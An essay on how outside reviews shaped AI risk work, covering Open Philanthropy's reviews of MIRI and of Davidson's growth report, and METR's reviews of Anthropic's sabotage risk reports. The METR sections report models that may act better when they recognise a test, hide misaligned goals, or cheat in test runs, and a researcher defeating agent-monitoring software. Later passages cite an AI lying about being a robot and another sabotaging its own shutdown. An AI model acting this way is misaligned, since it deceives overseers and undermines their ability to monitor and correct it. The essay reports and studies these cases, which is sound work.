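Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided on $500,000 for one year. It gave several reasons for making a grant at all: MIRI had worked on the dangers of AI long before most people, the reviewers might have misjudged its research, and its senior staff had spent so much time on the review that they deserved some payment.

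### What MIRI answered

MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and that the criticisms were reasonable. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered the reviews point by point. He agreed that the paper "Inductive Coherence" was not very interesting by itself. It gave a method for respecting logical relations between statements, and a companion paper gave one for learning from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and trying to combine them had led MIRI to a more general result called logical induction.

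Soares replied to the point about running time that the existing ideal methods of reasoning could not be computed at all, so an algorithm that could be, even if it took absurdly long, was progress. This is a fair defence of the paper as theory, but it doesn't help the decision-maker the professor had in mind, who needs a usable answer soon.

Unusually, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Soares to predict the reviews before any came in.

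| Paper | Soares: bad | Soares: "meh" | Soares: good | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Companion paper on learning patterns | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressed |
| Proof-checking software | 25% | 65% | 10% | Enthusiastic |

He did well on the first two papers and badly on the third. He also foresaw the complaint that the companion paper ignored standard simplifications from its field.

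These predictions affect how much the reviews should count. MIRI had warned that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Suppose that strong work of this kind gets a lukewarm review 80% of the time and weak work 95% of the time. Someone who started at even odds should then believe, after a lukewarm review, that the work is weak with probability

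0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

Open Philanthropy reported MIRI's warning but saw no compelling alternative. A different choice of papers might have helped. Soares had counted "Inductive Coherence" and its companion paper as one result, but Open Philanthropy counted them separately. He had also listed another paper that he thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing outsiders, but it was not among the five Open Philanthropy had assessed.

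### One favourable review

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a much larger grant to MIRI, $3.75 million over three years, and gave two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had by then made enough other AI grants that a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. MIRI's announcement, *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), reproduced the passage about the favourable review.

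A forum post, *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, complained that a grant more than seven times as large as the previous one had a much shorter explanation, which relied on one anonymous expert. It added that no peer-reviewed journal had published the logical induction paper in the two years since it went online. The post exaggerates the increase somewhat, because the new grant covered three years and was 2.5 times as large per year. It also leaves out the second reason for the grant, which matters because Open Philanthropy had said it would not generally make such a grant based on one review.

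The complaint about openness is stronger. Anyone could read most of the 2016 reviews and decide whether the professors had understood the papers, but the 2017 announcement described the reviewer's reputation and enthusiasm without giving the reviewer's arguments.

The two decisions also look odd together. Open Philanthropy turned down a grant of $1.5 million a year after mostly unimpressed reviews from eight academics, then approved $1.25 million a year after one enthusiastic review. A funder can defend this if it is looking for a small chance of something extremely valuable, because one excellent judge's enthusiasm is evidence of such a chance. But a funder that keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast, so outsiders need to know how many people it asked. Open Philanthropy said only that it had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was similarly excited.

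After a committee investigated the grant, Open Philanthropy (2019) added about $2.65 million over two years. This later support did not depend on a single reviewer in the way the earlier support had.

### Would AI make the economy explode?

Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) partly to test a forecast by Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. If economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, then AI that raises growth to 20–30% could not arrive this century. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". His introduction to the report, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, says the economy would then double every two or three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900.

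His main argument was that AI could restore a feedback loop that had sped up growth for most of history. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 people in richer countries began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. If AI systems can replace workers and researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those would produce more ideas.

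Several economists reviewed drafts, as did Garfinkel and Roodman, whose reviews of the other Open Philanthropy reports appear above. Anton Korinek, Ben Jones and an unnamed reviewer gave no probabilities in their published comments. Jones chose not to give one, though he thought 30% growth "very unlikely".

Jones first disputed Davidson's argument that a tenfold rise in growth, to 30% a year, had a precedent because growth had once risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was really 0.03%, it later rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make growth of 300% a year look possible. History reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points.

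Davidson broadly accepted this criticism and said he would rely less on the argument. He also asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, when growth had already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. An economist who expected another tenfold increase would have been right, while one who thought in percentage points would have dismissed 3% growth as absurd. The example is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth but a weak reason to expect it, because Davidson chose it knowing how it had turned out.

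### The bottleneck calculation

Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks limit growth. When people get very good at producing something, it becomes cheap and makes up a shrinking share of the economy. Farming was once about half of American output and is now a couple of percent, even though one farmer with one machine can harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Growth then depends on whatever people still do slowly. For example, self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

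He estimated that even if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson did the calculation himself and got a fourfold increase. Economists often model this with the formula

output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where A and B are output in each half of the tasks, both starting at 1, and ρ measures how easily one kind of task can stand in for the other. With a negative ρ the two halves are hard to substitute. If A becomes infinite, the first term disappears and output becomes (½)^(1/ρ). Davidson used ρ = −½, which gives

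(½)^(−2) = 4.

To get Jones's 50% from the same formula, ρ has to be about −1.7, so that tasks are much harder to substitute.

The two men therefore disagreed about a quantity that economists can try to measure, unlike in most of the exchanges about Carlsmith's premises. Even Davidson's figure allows only a short period of explosive growth. At 30% a year, output quadruples in 5.3 years and rises by 50% in about a year and a half. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI stayed limited to certain services. He thought AI systems might then move on to something else people value, such as inventing treatments that greatly extend life or designing robots for physical work.

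They came closer to agreeing on how long explosive growth might last. Jones thought that a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that plausibility falls as the period gets longer. Neither persuaded the other about politics. Jones expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to block AI from replacing them. Davidson replied that if even one region let AI automate its economy, the others would probably copy it or be left far behind.

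The unnamed reviewer, who spent about seven hours on the report, raised a different limit in *Comments from reviewer*. The reviewer supposed that no one could want to consume more than $4 billion a year, roughly the annual growth in Bill Gates's fortune. At 30% growth, the average person would reach that level in about 46 years, and it is unclear what purpose further growth would serve. At 2% growth, reaching it would take at least 600 years, so the question hardly matters.

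### Growth in what?

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek questioned gross world product (GWP) as a measure. GWP counts what people consume and invest, so most of the energy and maintenance that an AI system uses would count only as inputs to something else. He described an island of humans that trades with an island of AIs. The AIs' economy nearly doubles every year, while the humans get some wonderful new services but pay more and more for energy, so their own measured output rises only modestly.

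Korinek considered this one of his central scenarios, and it is awkward for Cotra as well as Davidson. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on world growth, so under her definition AI could take over most useful work without counting as transformative. Davidson told Jones that he wanted to separate human output from AI output more clearly in future, and credited Korinek's review for raising the scenario.

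The questionnaire Korinek answered was quite different from the one for the power-seeking report. Its questions covered whether the framing made sense, which objections were missing, how far to trust particular growth models and whether Davidson should publish at all. Asked whether those models could predict when transformative AI would arrive, Korinek agreed that they could not, because they forecast explosive growth only once something like it already exists.

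Davidson later added notes to the review describing his changes. He had rewritten the argument in terms of all the inputs that an economy can accumulate, where before he had focused on capital and labour. He had also clarified which inputs the models explain and which they take as given, and made clear that every growth model might leave out something important. These changes improved the explanation and caveats more than they altered the conclusion, but a reader can trace each change to the objection that prompted it.

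### A probability with too many digits

Davidson's other report estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive using almost no information about AI itself. He treated each year since 1956, when the field began, as one attempt that might succeed. The method starts with a guess about the first year's chance of success and lowers the chance after every failure. In a simple version, a first-year chance of 1 in N falls to 1 in (N + n) after n failed years. For N = 100 and 64 failures, the chance of success within the next 16 years is

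1 − 163/179 ≈ 0.089, or 8.9%.

With N = 1,000 it is only 1.5%. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can observe the right value of N.

Hájek and Strasser made this kind of objection in their published review. They thought Davidson's final figure of 7.3% summarized his conclusion nicely, but that the decimal place hid how vague the question was and how many arbitrary choices went into the answer. They recommended a wider range. A reader could accept this objection to the estimate's precision and still believe the true figure is around 7%.

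### Private readers and paid evaluators

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write, had private readers before it came out in April 2025. In June the blogger titotal published a detailed criticism of the model behind its dates. Because the early readers' comments were private, outsiders can't tell whether any of them had already warned the authors about the same faults. If the authors ignored a warning, they need a reason to answer their reviewers, but if they never received one, they need reviewers who will check the model itself.

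The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already available, and publishes their evaluations. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* presents evaluations of a 2019 paper that Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, and to which he had referred Davidson for his technological objections. Benzell gave the paper an overall rating of 80 and thought it could treat saving more thoroughly. Trammell, who had also reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, gave it 92 and considered it the best economics paper so far on a hugely important subject. The page distinguishes the evaluators' own words from summaries that an AI drafted and a project member edited.

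An evaluator who rates the paper 92 is judging its quality, and may still expect AI not to speed up growth at all. Reviewers of the MIRI papers also judged quality, Davidson's reviewers answered questions about reasoning, and only Carlsmith's had to assign a number to each claim.

### When a review can still change something

Timing limited what each review could do. MIRI had already finished the papers that its reviewers criticised, so the reviews could influence the grant and perhaps later research. The Unjournal's evaluators read a paper that had been in print for some time, so their evaluations could help readers decide how far to trust it but came too late to improve that version. Davidson's reviewers saw drafts. The drawback of early review is that the public then reads objections to passages that no longer exist. Without Davidson's notes, readers could not easily tell which of Korinek's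 criticisms still applied.

Whether reviewers could answer the author's reply also made a difference. Soares answered anonymous reviewers in a separate document, and they had no chance to respond publicly. Jones and Davidson each wrote twice. The second round allowed Jones to concede that his comparison with all of human history might have been overstated, and Davidson to test the 50% estimate that Jones had just introduced.

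## What changes when an AI company invites the review?

An AI company can show a reviewer evidence that outsiders never see, but it also controls what the reviewer may look at and publish. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published three reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but in the third review it thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this and agreed only because of what it knew from elsewhere.

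### An argument about one model

A company risk report is a developer's own argument that the danger from a particular model is acceptably low. Carlsmith forecast what AI systems in general might do by 2070, and no product depended on his answer. Anthropic writes about models it has already built. It promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, that these reports will explain how it decided whether to keep developing and deploying the models, so it has a financial stake in the conclusion. Much of its evidence is also confidential, because publishing it could help competitors or people who want to misuse the models.

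*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these reports, written as practice for obligations the company might face later. It assesses "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its makers' intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, one of the four authors, had helped run Open Philanthropy when it commissioned its reviews.

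According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine routes to catastrophe, including poor work on safety research and interference with government decisions. It also gave three general reasons to expect little danger: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

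Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises, so one weak premise lowered his overall estimate. Anthropic's three reasons back each other up, because a model with dangerous goals would still need the skill to act on them unnoticed. METR could therefore find fault with two of the reasons and still accept the conclusion.

Neither side gave a probability. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed, calling it "low" in one part of its review and "very low" in another. Open Philanthropy had asked Carlsmith's reviewers for numbers to avoid this kind of vagueness. If each of the nine routes carried a 0.1% risk, the total could be as high as 0.9%, and readers can't tell whether either side would call that very low.

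### What METR could see

METR began its first official review on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, samples of test data and some internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.

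One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be unreliable. Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which works less well if training has put pressure on what the model writes there. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. A reader of the published text could not have caught the mistake, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

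METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computation had gone into its models. It had planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but by publication it had spoken to only one. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is reassuring but a weak check.

For the second review, METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. For the third, METR received the questions from an important staff survey, but only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with some of the respondents.

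### Where the arguments were weak

| Published | Subject | METR on the risk | Main weakness | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that it was low | Tests might miss hidden misbehaviour | Anthropic revised its drafts, and METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible | The same, plus little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues |
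| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research | Agreed that it was very low, but not on Anthropic's evidence | Reliance on a survey of 16 employees | METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey |

METR sorted its objections by severity. A "significant" issue created real uncertainty about a claim, while a "critical" one would probably have changed the report's main conclusion. METR listed no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

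In both sabotage reviews, METR worried that a model might recognise a test and behave better because of it. It was also unimpressed by trials in which Anthropic's auditors had found flaws planted in a model. Those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that the auditors would find a subtle one.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also used its own evidence. It counted 19 test runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. It suspected that Anthropic's tests had missed other misbehaviour of this kind. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests.

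The weakest evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on their opinions because Opus 4.6 was too good for most of its older tests of autonomy. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none of them thought so.

Five had at first answered differently. Three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. METR thought this could push people towards the reassuring option, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. Four of them then chose that option. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the fifth never answered the question directly. In its March review, METR had written that all five changed their answers.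 It learned otherwise from Anthropic, so even a careful reviewer can repeat a company's mistake until the company corrects it.

The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. The most sceptical was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Open Philanthropy's form for Carlsmith's reviewers would have distinguished between the two. METR also objected that AI could dangerously speed up AI research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

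METR (2026) wrote that, with only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. In March, METR (2026) had also said it would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that kind of evidence before a release, so these reviews can't show that METR would have been equally confident about Opus 4.6 when Anthropic was deciding whether to launch it.

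### How independent was METR?

METR described its procedure in an appendix to each review and mentioned no fee, so it is unclear whether Anthropic paid for the work.

A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to read each review before publication. In 2025 the company made no changes, and METR understood that the check was only meant to catch confidential information. In 2026 Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. The only redaction was one minor point, which METR reworded in March to reveal less about how the new model differed from the old one. Anthropic also let METR tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions.

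Anthropic let METR publish its verdict that the company's evidence was inadequate, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But METR had still accepted the company's conclusion. A harder test would be a case where the reviewer thought a model was too dangerous to release and the company wanted to release it. None of the three reviews involved that kind of disagreement.

Anthropic decided what to redact in the first report and asked METR for a public opinion on its choices. METR thought the redactions were reasonable but recommended summarising some of the missing information, which Anthropic did. METR thought all five redactions in the second report were justified, though it believed Anthropic could safely have published part of one passage.

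The third report had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the full survey. METR did not review whether the company should have left that evidence out. A report without marked redactions can therefore still give readers too little evidence to check its argument.

Private answers created a similar problem. METR dropped or downgraded several objections in its March review after Anthropic sent it explanations that readers often can't see. However, METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised reports in 2026, and listed the objections it had removed. Like Davidson's notes on Korinek's review, this lets readers see what changed in response to criticism.

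METR also risks losing access if it writes a harsh review, because it works with several AI companies and needs their cooperation for much of what it publishes. An outsider without these ties could write more freely, but would not have learned about the pressure on the model's reasoning or the employee who never answered. For now, it is probably better to have a reviewer with access who states what it could not check, as METR did.

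### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It has to seek an outside review only if a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic's working test was whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
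- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar". Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has met that condition, so if it underestimates a model, it may also conclude that it doesn't need a reviewer. This makes METR's objections to the survey more serious, because the survey was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 was still far enough from automating research.

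When a review is required, Anthropic must choose people with relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, which still allows heavy dependence. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. On paper, this gives them more freedom than METR had in 2026.

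Outside reviewers' criticism may come too late to affect executives' decisions about a risk report. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report before sending it to the board. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, though Anthropic wants to work towards finishing reviews before the board considers a report. METR's first three official reviews took 69, 29 and 63 days from start to publication.

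In April 2026 Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust can now request an external review and must approve the reviewers. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows a review that the Trust requests to be private, and allows the company to give different sections to different experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least request one next time.

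Other developers have also given METR access, on varying terms. OpenAI responded to a similar list of assumptions for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, but such an evaluation measures what a model can do and doesn't necessarily judge a company's whole argument about risk. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from their internal use of AI. The terms were an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements because the companies had no right to approve the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR still warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

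### Embedded evaluators and audits

A reviewer who works inside a company can test its safeguards directly instead of relying on descriptions of them. One METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour (METR, 2026). The researcher could defeat it with modest effort, but METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. A reviewer who only read Anthropic's documents might well have missed this weakness.

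In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could examine a model while the company is still deciding what to do with it. But they would need the company's permission to be there, and after months of sharing an office with a development team, they may find it harder to criticise its work.

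Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so companies subject to the law will not be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting reviewers. An audit is usually narrower than an invited critique, because an auditor checks whether a company has met a set of requirements, while a critic can ask whether its reasoning is good. Anthropic's policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework, provides for both kinds of scrutiny. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were sound. The third party could confirm that Anthropic had published its risk report on time without asking whether 16 employees' opinions were enough to support it.

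A legal right of access could still solve METR's problem of getting interviews. METR found potential interviewees partly through an open call for volunteers and managed only one interview in the first review. Auditors who could require employees to answer would do better, provided they knew what to ask. Auditors with that knowledge may be hard to find, since Anthropic acknowledged that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for the kind of review it wanted.

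## Did the reviews change the reports' influence?

The reviews seem to have had little effect on the two reports' influence. Popular summaries either left out the reviews or mentioned that experts had reviewed the reports, and seldom described what the reviewers said. Nobody has publicly linked an AI safety grant to a review of either report. The clearest effect was on later research, where several people reused the probabilities or questions from the reviews of the power-seeking report.

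The reviews had an effect if the reports' influence differed from what it would have been had Open Philanthropy published the same reports without reviews. The best test would be an experiment in which half of the readers get only a report, the other half also get its reviews, and everyone then gives an estimate. Nobody appears to have run one. The available evidence is scattered, such as an author crediting a reviewer for a new number or a grant decision mentioning a review. It misses some effects, since people can change their minds without explaining why.

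The authors left little evidence that the reviews influenced them. Cotra moved her dates earlier and Carlsmith at least doubled his estimate of the risk, but neither credited a reviewer. The superforecasters later made Carlsmith somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, though he gave no new figure. In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but in a later reply under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he put the chance above 50% by about 2031. He also wrote that Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, had been closer to the truth in an earlier exchange, but he didn't mention Kokotajlo's review.

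### What reached ordinary readers

Karnofsky presented the reports to a general audience in his 2021 blog series, *The Most Important Century*, and called Cotra's framework the main factor in his forecasts. In the roadmap at the front, he noted that most of the key reports had received "external expert review", but he didn't describe any of the reviewers' objections. In the collected edition, links to the reviews appear 140 pages later, in a note to a table.

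In the article that contains the table, Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers had disagreed significantly with the reports, but said that none of their points seemed to show a report contradicting a clear expert consensus. That test is easy to pass, because he also argued that no field of experts studies these questions. Some of the best-known criticism also did not exist yet when he said that his thesis had survived expert review. His article appeared in September 2021, three months before Carlsmith published the first reviews of the power-seeking report and seven months before Lin wrote hers.

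He listed six uncertain estimates and assumptions behind Cotra's model, including future advances in software, and warned against treating its forecasts as highly reliable. But he did not attribute any of the six to a reviewer, so readers could not tell whether the reviews had influenced the list.

Readers could also come away with a lower number than the author's. Karnofsky summarised Cotra's forecast for 2036 as more than 10%, though her best guess was 18%. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had already complained that Karnofsky did the same in a 2016 essay, arguing that people remember the bottom of a range if that is all a writer gives. A table of reviewers' estimates can correct this only for people who see it.

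80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), written for people choosing a career, has much in common with Carlsmith's argument. Fenwick and Qureshi expect companies to build AI systems with long-term goals, a good understanding of their situation and very advanced abilities. They divide the case for concern into five claims but don't assign them probabilities. They support the claims with incidents such as an AI lying to a hired worker about being a robot and another trying to sabotage its own shutdown. The 2022 article that theirs replaced argued mostly from theory. Now that writers can cite such incidents, they have less need of Carlsmith's 5% estimate or of the reviewers who disputed it.

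A short summary may include a report's estimate and little else. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a forum summary of Carlsmith's report, gives his 5% and the later increase to more than 10% in consecutive sentences, with no reviewer's estimate beside them. Carlsmith did try to direct readers to the criticism by linking to the reviews on the first page of a later version of his report, next to links to slides and an audio version. The abstract below those links still gives his own estimate but none of the reviewers'.

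There is too little evidence about newspapers and policy papers to judge how they treated the reviews.

### Critics who did not read the reviews

In 2022, Simon and Vasco examined Karnofsky's timelines to find weaknesses. They fitted six probability curves to the forecasts in three reports, combined these into four more, and checked whether his forecast was consistent with the results. They called the reviewers "seemingly credible" based on a list of names and jobs, but did not analyse the reviews.

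The biological anchors report had seven listed reviewers, one of them anonymous. The others included Lin, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, a doctoral student, and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reviewed the power-seeking report and are also listed as reviewers for Open Philanthropy's other reports, so the funder drew partly on the same small group.

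Simon and Vasco were open about what they had skipped. A reviewer's job title is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer agreed with the report. Someone who read only Simon and Vasco's summary would learn that credible experts had reviewed nearly all the reports, and could easily take that as approval. Simon and Vasco wrote their critique to find faults, so less motivated readers probably checked even less.

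A commenter on their work pointed them to the reviews of Carlsmith's report, which contain several people's estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. By May 2024, 13 posts and five comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum had linked to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, counting only once each of the five posts that appeared on both forums. At least four of the posts were written by Carlsmith or Lifland or reported Lifland's views.

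These numbers can't fairly be compared with academic citations of the report, because scholars usually cite papers rather than comments in shared online documents. Cotra's report ranked second among people's sources for timelines in a March 2023 survey, which is the closest thing to a measure of its influence. No similar survey is known for its reviews.

### Readers who used the numbers

Some readers engaged closely with the power-seeking reviews. One commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* laughed at Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% and recommended training in how to give probabilities. Another also found some of the figures ridiculous, but pointed out that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, because when there are millions of possible outcomes, most must be very unlikely. Garfinkel, who had written one of the reviews, found that the collection helped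 him understand where people disagreed.

Another reader worked through the argument and arrived at about 50%, while admitting to having "hopelessly anchored" on the report. Like Soares, this reader merged the last three premises, and gave them a combined probability of 95%. Carlsmith's figures for those premises multiply to

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25, or 25%.

The reader's estimate for everything before them must therefore have been about

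0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

With Carlsmith's 25% for the later premises, the total would have been about 13% instead of 50%. The reader differed from Carlsmith partly because his fourth premise concerns systems already in use, but programmers run software hundreds of times before releasing it, and a dangerous AI might escape during one of those tests. This objection is much more useful than just saying 5% is too low, because Carlsmith could answer it by asking how well developers will isolate their tests.

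The reader needed Carlsmith's premises for this, but may not have needed the reviews. Soares's review showed that merging premises was reasonable, though the reader claimed to have thought of it independently.

### Later research

The table was still easy to miss. In October 2022, someone who wanted to study the separate steps of AI risk asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone besides Carlsmith had put numbers on them. A reply linked to the table, which had been public for ten months, and the questioner was amazed not to have known about it.

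The superforecaster project reused the method as well as the data. Good Judgment gave its forecasters nearly the same form, but added a question about whether multiplying premises makes estimates too low. Soares had criticised the form's structure for this problem, and the question referred forecasters to his comments, according to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. This is one of the few effects of the reviews that outsiders can trace from an objection to a change.

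Other links show that the reviews got attention but are little evidence of influence. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund linked to the reviews when it announced a prize for arguments about AI. LessWrong's users vote each year on which older posts have lasting value, and the forum's January 2023 article on highlights and prizes from its review of 2021 also links to the reviews, though the link doesn't show that they won anything.

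Cotra's report influenced later research mostly through its public spreadsheet. Kokotajlo recalled going through her inputs, changing those he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. In the comments under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he agreed that his later work on short timelines built on hers. Another participant thought he was giving her too much credit. Yudkowsky objected that a method that can produce either 2030 or 2050 only dresses up an intuition. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. Neither mentioned the reviews of her report.

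### Did mistaken forecasts control the grants?

Yudkowsky started that discussion in 2025 when he accused Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford of having been badly wrong about AI. He said that their mistaken estimates had controlled funding and that they had promoted those estimates at the expense of better ones. His two main examples were Cotra's median of about 30 years and Carlsmith's 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that these figures represented Open Philanthropy's view and would affect whether it funded MIRI, the institute he co-founded.

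He invited people to prove him wrong but set a strict standard. They had to show that, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, either people who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial funding, or the funder had used its reputation to promote such views. Internal debates and talks by invited dissenters would not count.

A researcher who had worked at an AI centre with Open Philanthropy funding accepted that a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin roughly described the organisation's views around 2020. But he doubted that these views had much effect on grants for technical research, since people usually try to help in futures where AI comes soon and is dangerous, expecting to have more influence there. He also remembered a staff member refusing to share their view on a question with him, so that researchers would not adopt it to please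 the funder.

A made-up example shows how a funder with a late median can still pay for urgent work. Suppose that one project is worth 100 units if AI arrives by 2036 and nothing otherwise, while a slower project is worth 8 units if AI arrives later and nothing otherwise. A funder that gives arrival by 2036 a 10% chance will value the projects at

0.10 × 100 = 10 and 0.90 × 8 = 7.2.

The funder should choose the urgent project even though it thinks AI will probably come later. If the chance were 35%, Cotra's revised figure, the urgent project would be worth 35 units. The funder would make the same choice but would have a reason to spend far more.

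Karnofsky made a similar defence, writing that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". While overseeing the AI work between 2016 and 2022, he had spent significant time asking what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share but not the exact odds of every future price. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse, because many of them wanted less work on policy and more money spent quickly.

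The best documentary evidence from the funder is a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky said his belief in a more than 10% chance of advanced AI within 20 years was important to giving the subject such high priority. Another commenter cited this to show that the possibility of early AI had guided the grants. The essay predates Cotra's draft by four years, so the main decision to fund AI safety can't have depended on her report or its reviews.

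The same commenter had thought Carlsmith's low estimate silly when it came out, and believed that most people making AI grants at Open Philanthropy had higher estimates. Another participant, who had no inside knowledge, doubted that Carlsmith's report had much influence inside the organisation and guessed that criticism from many sides would have reduced whatever influence it had. No one else in the discussion came closer to crediting the reviews with an effect on funding.

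Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He objected that if a funder describes disaster as distant and unlikely, it will attract researchers who write papers to suit that view, whatever it privately believes. He compared the situation to a sinking ship on which one passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats when a man in an expensive suit stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on serious water within the week.

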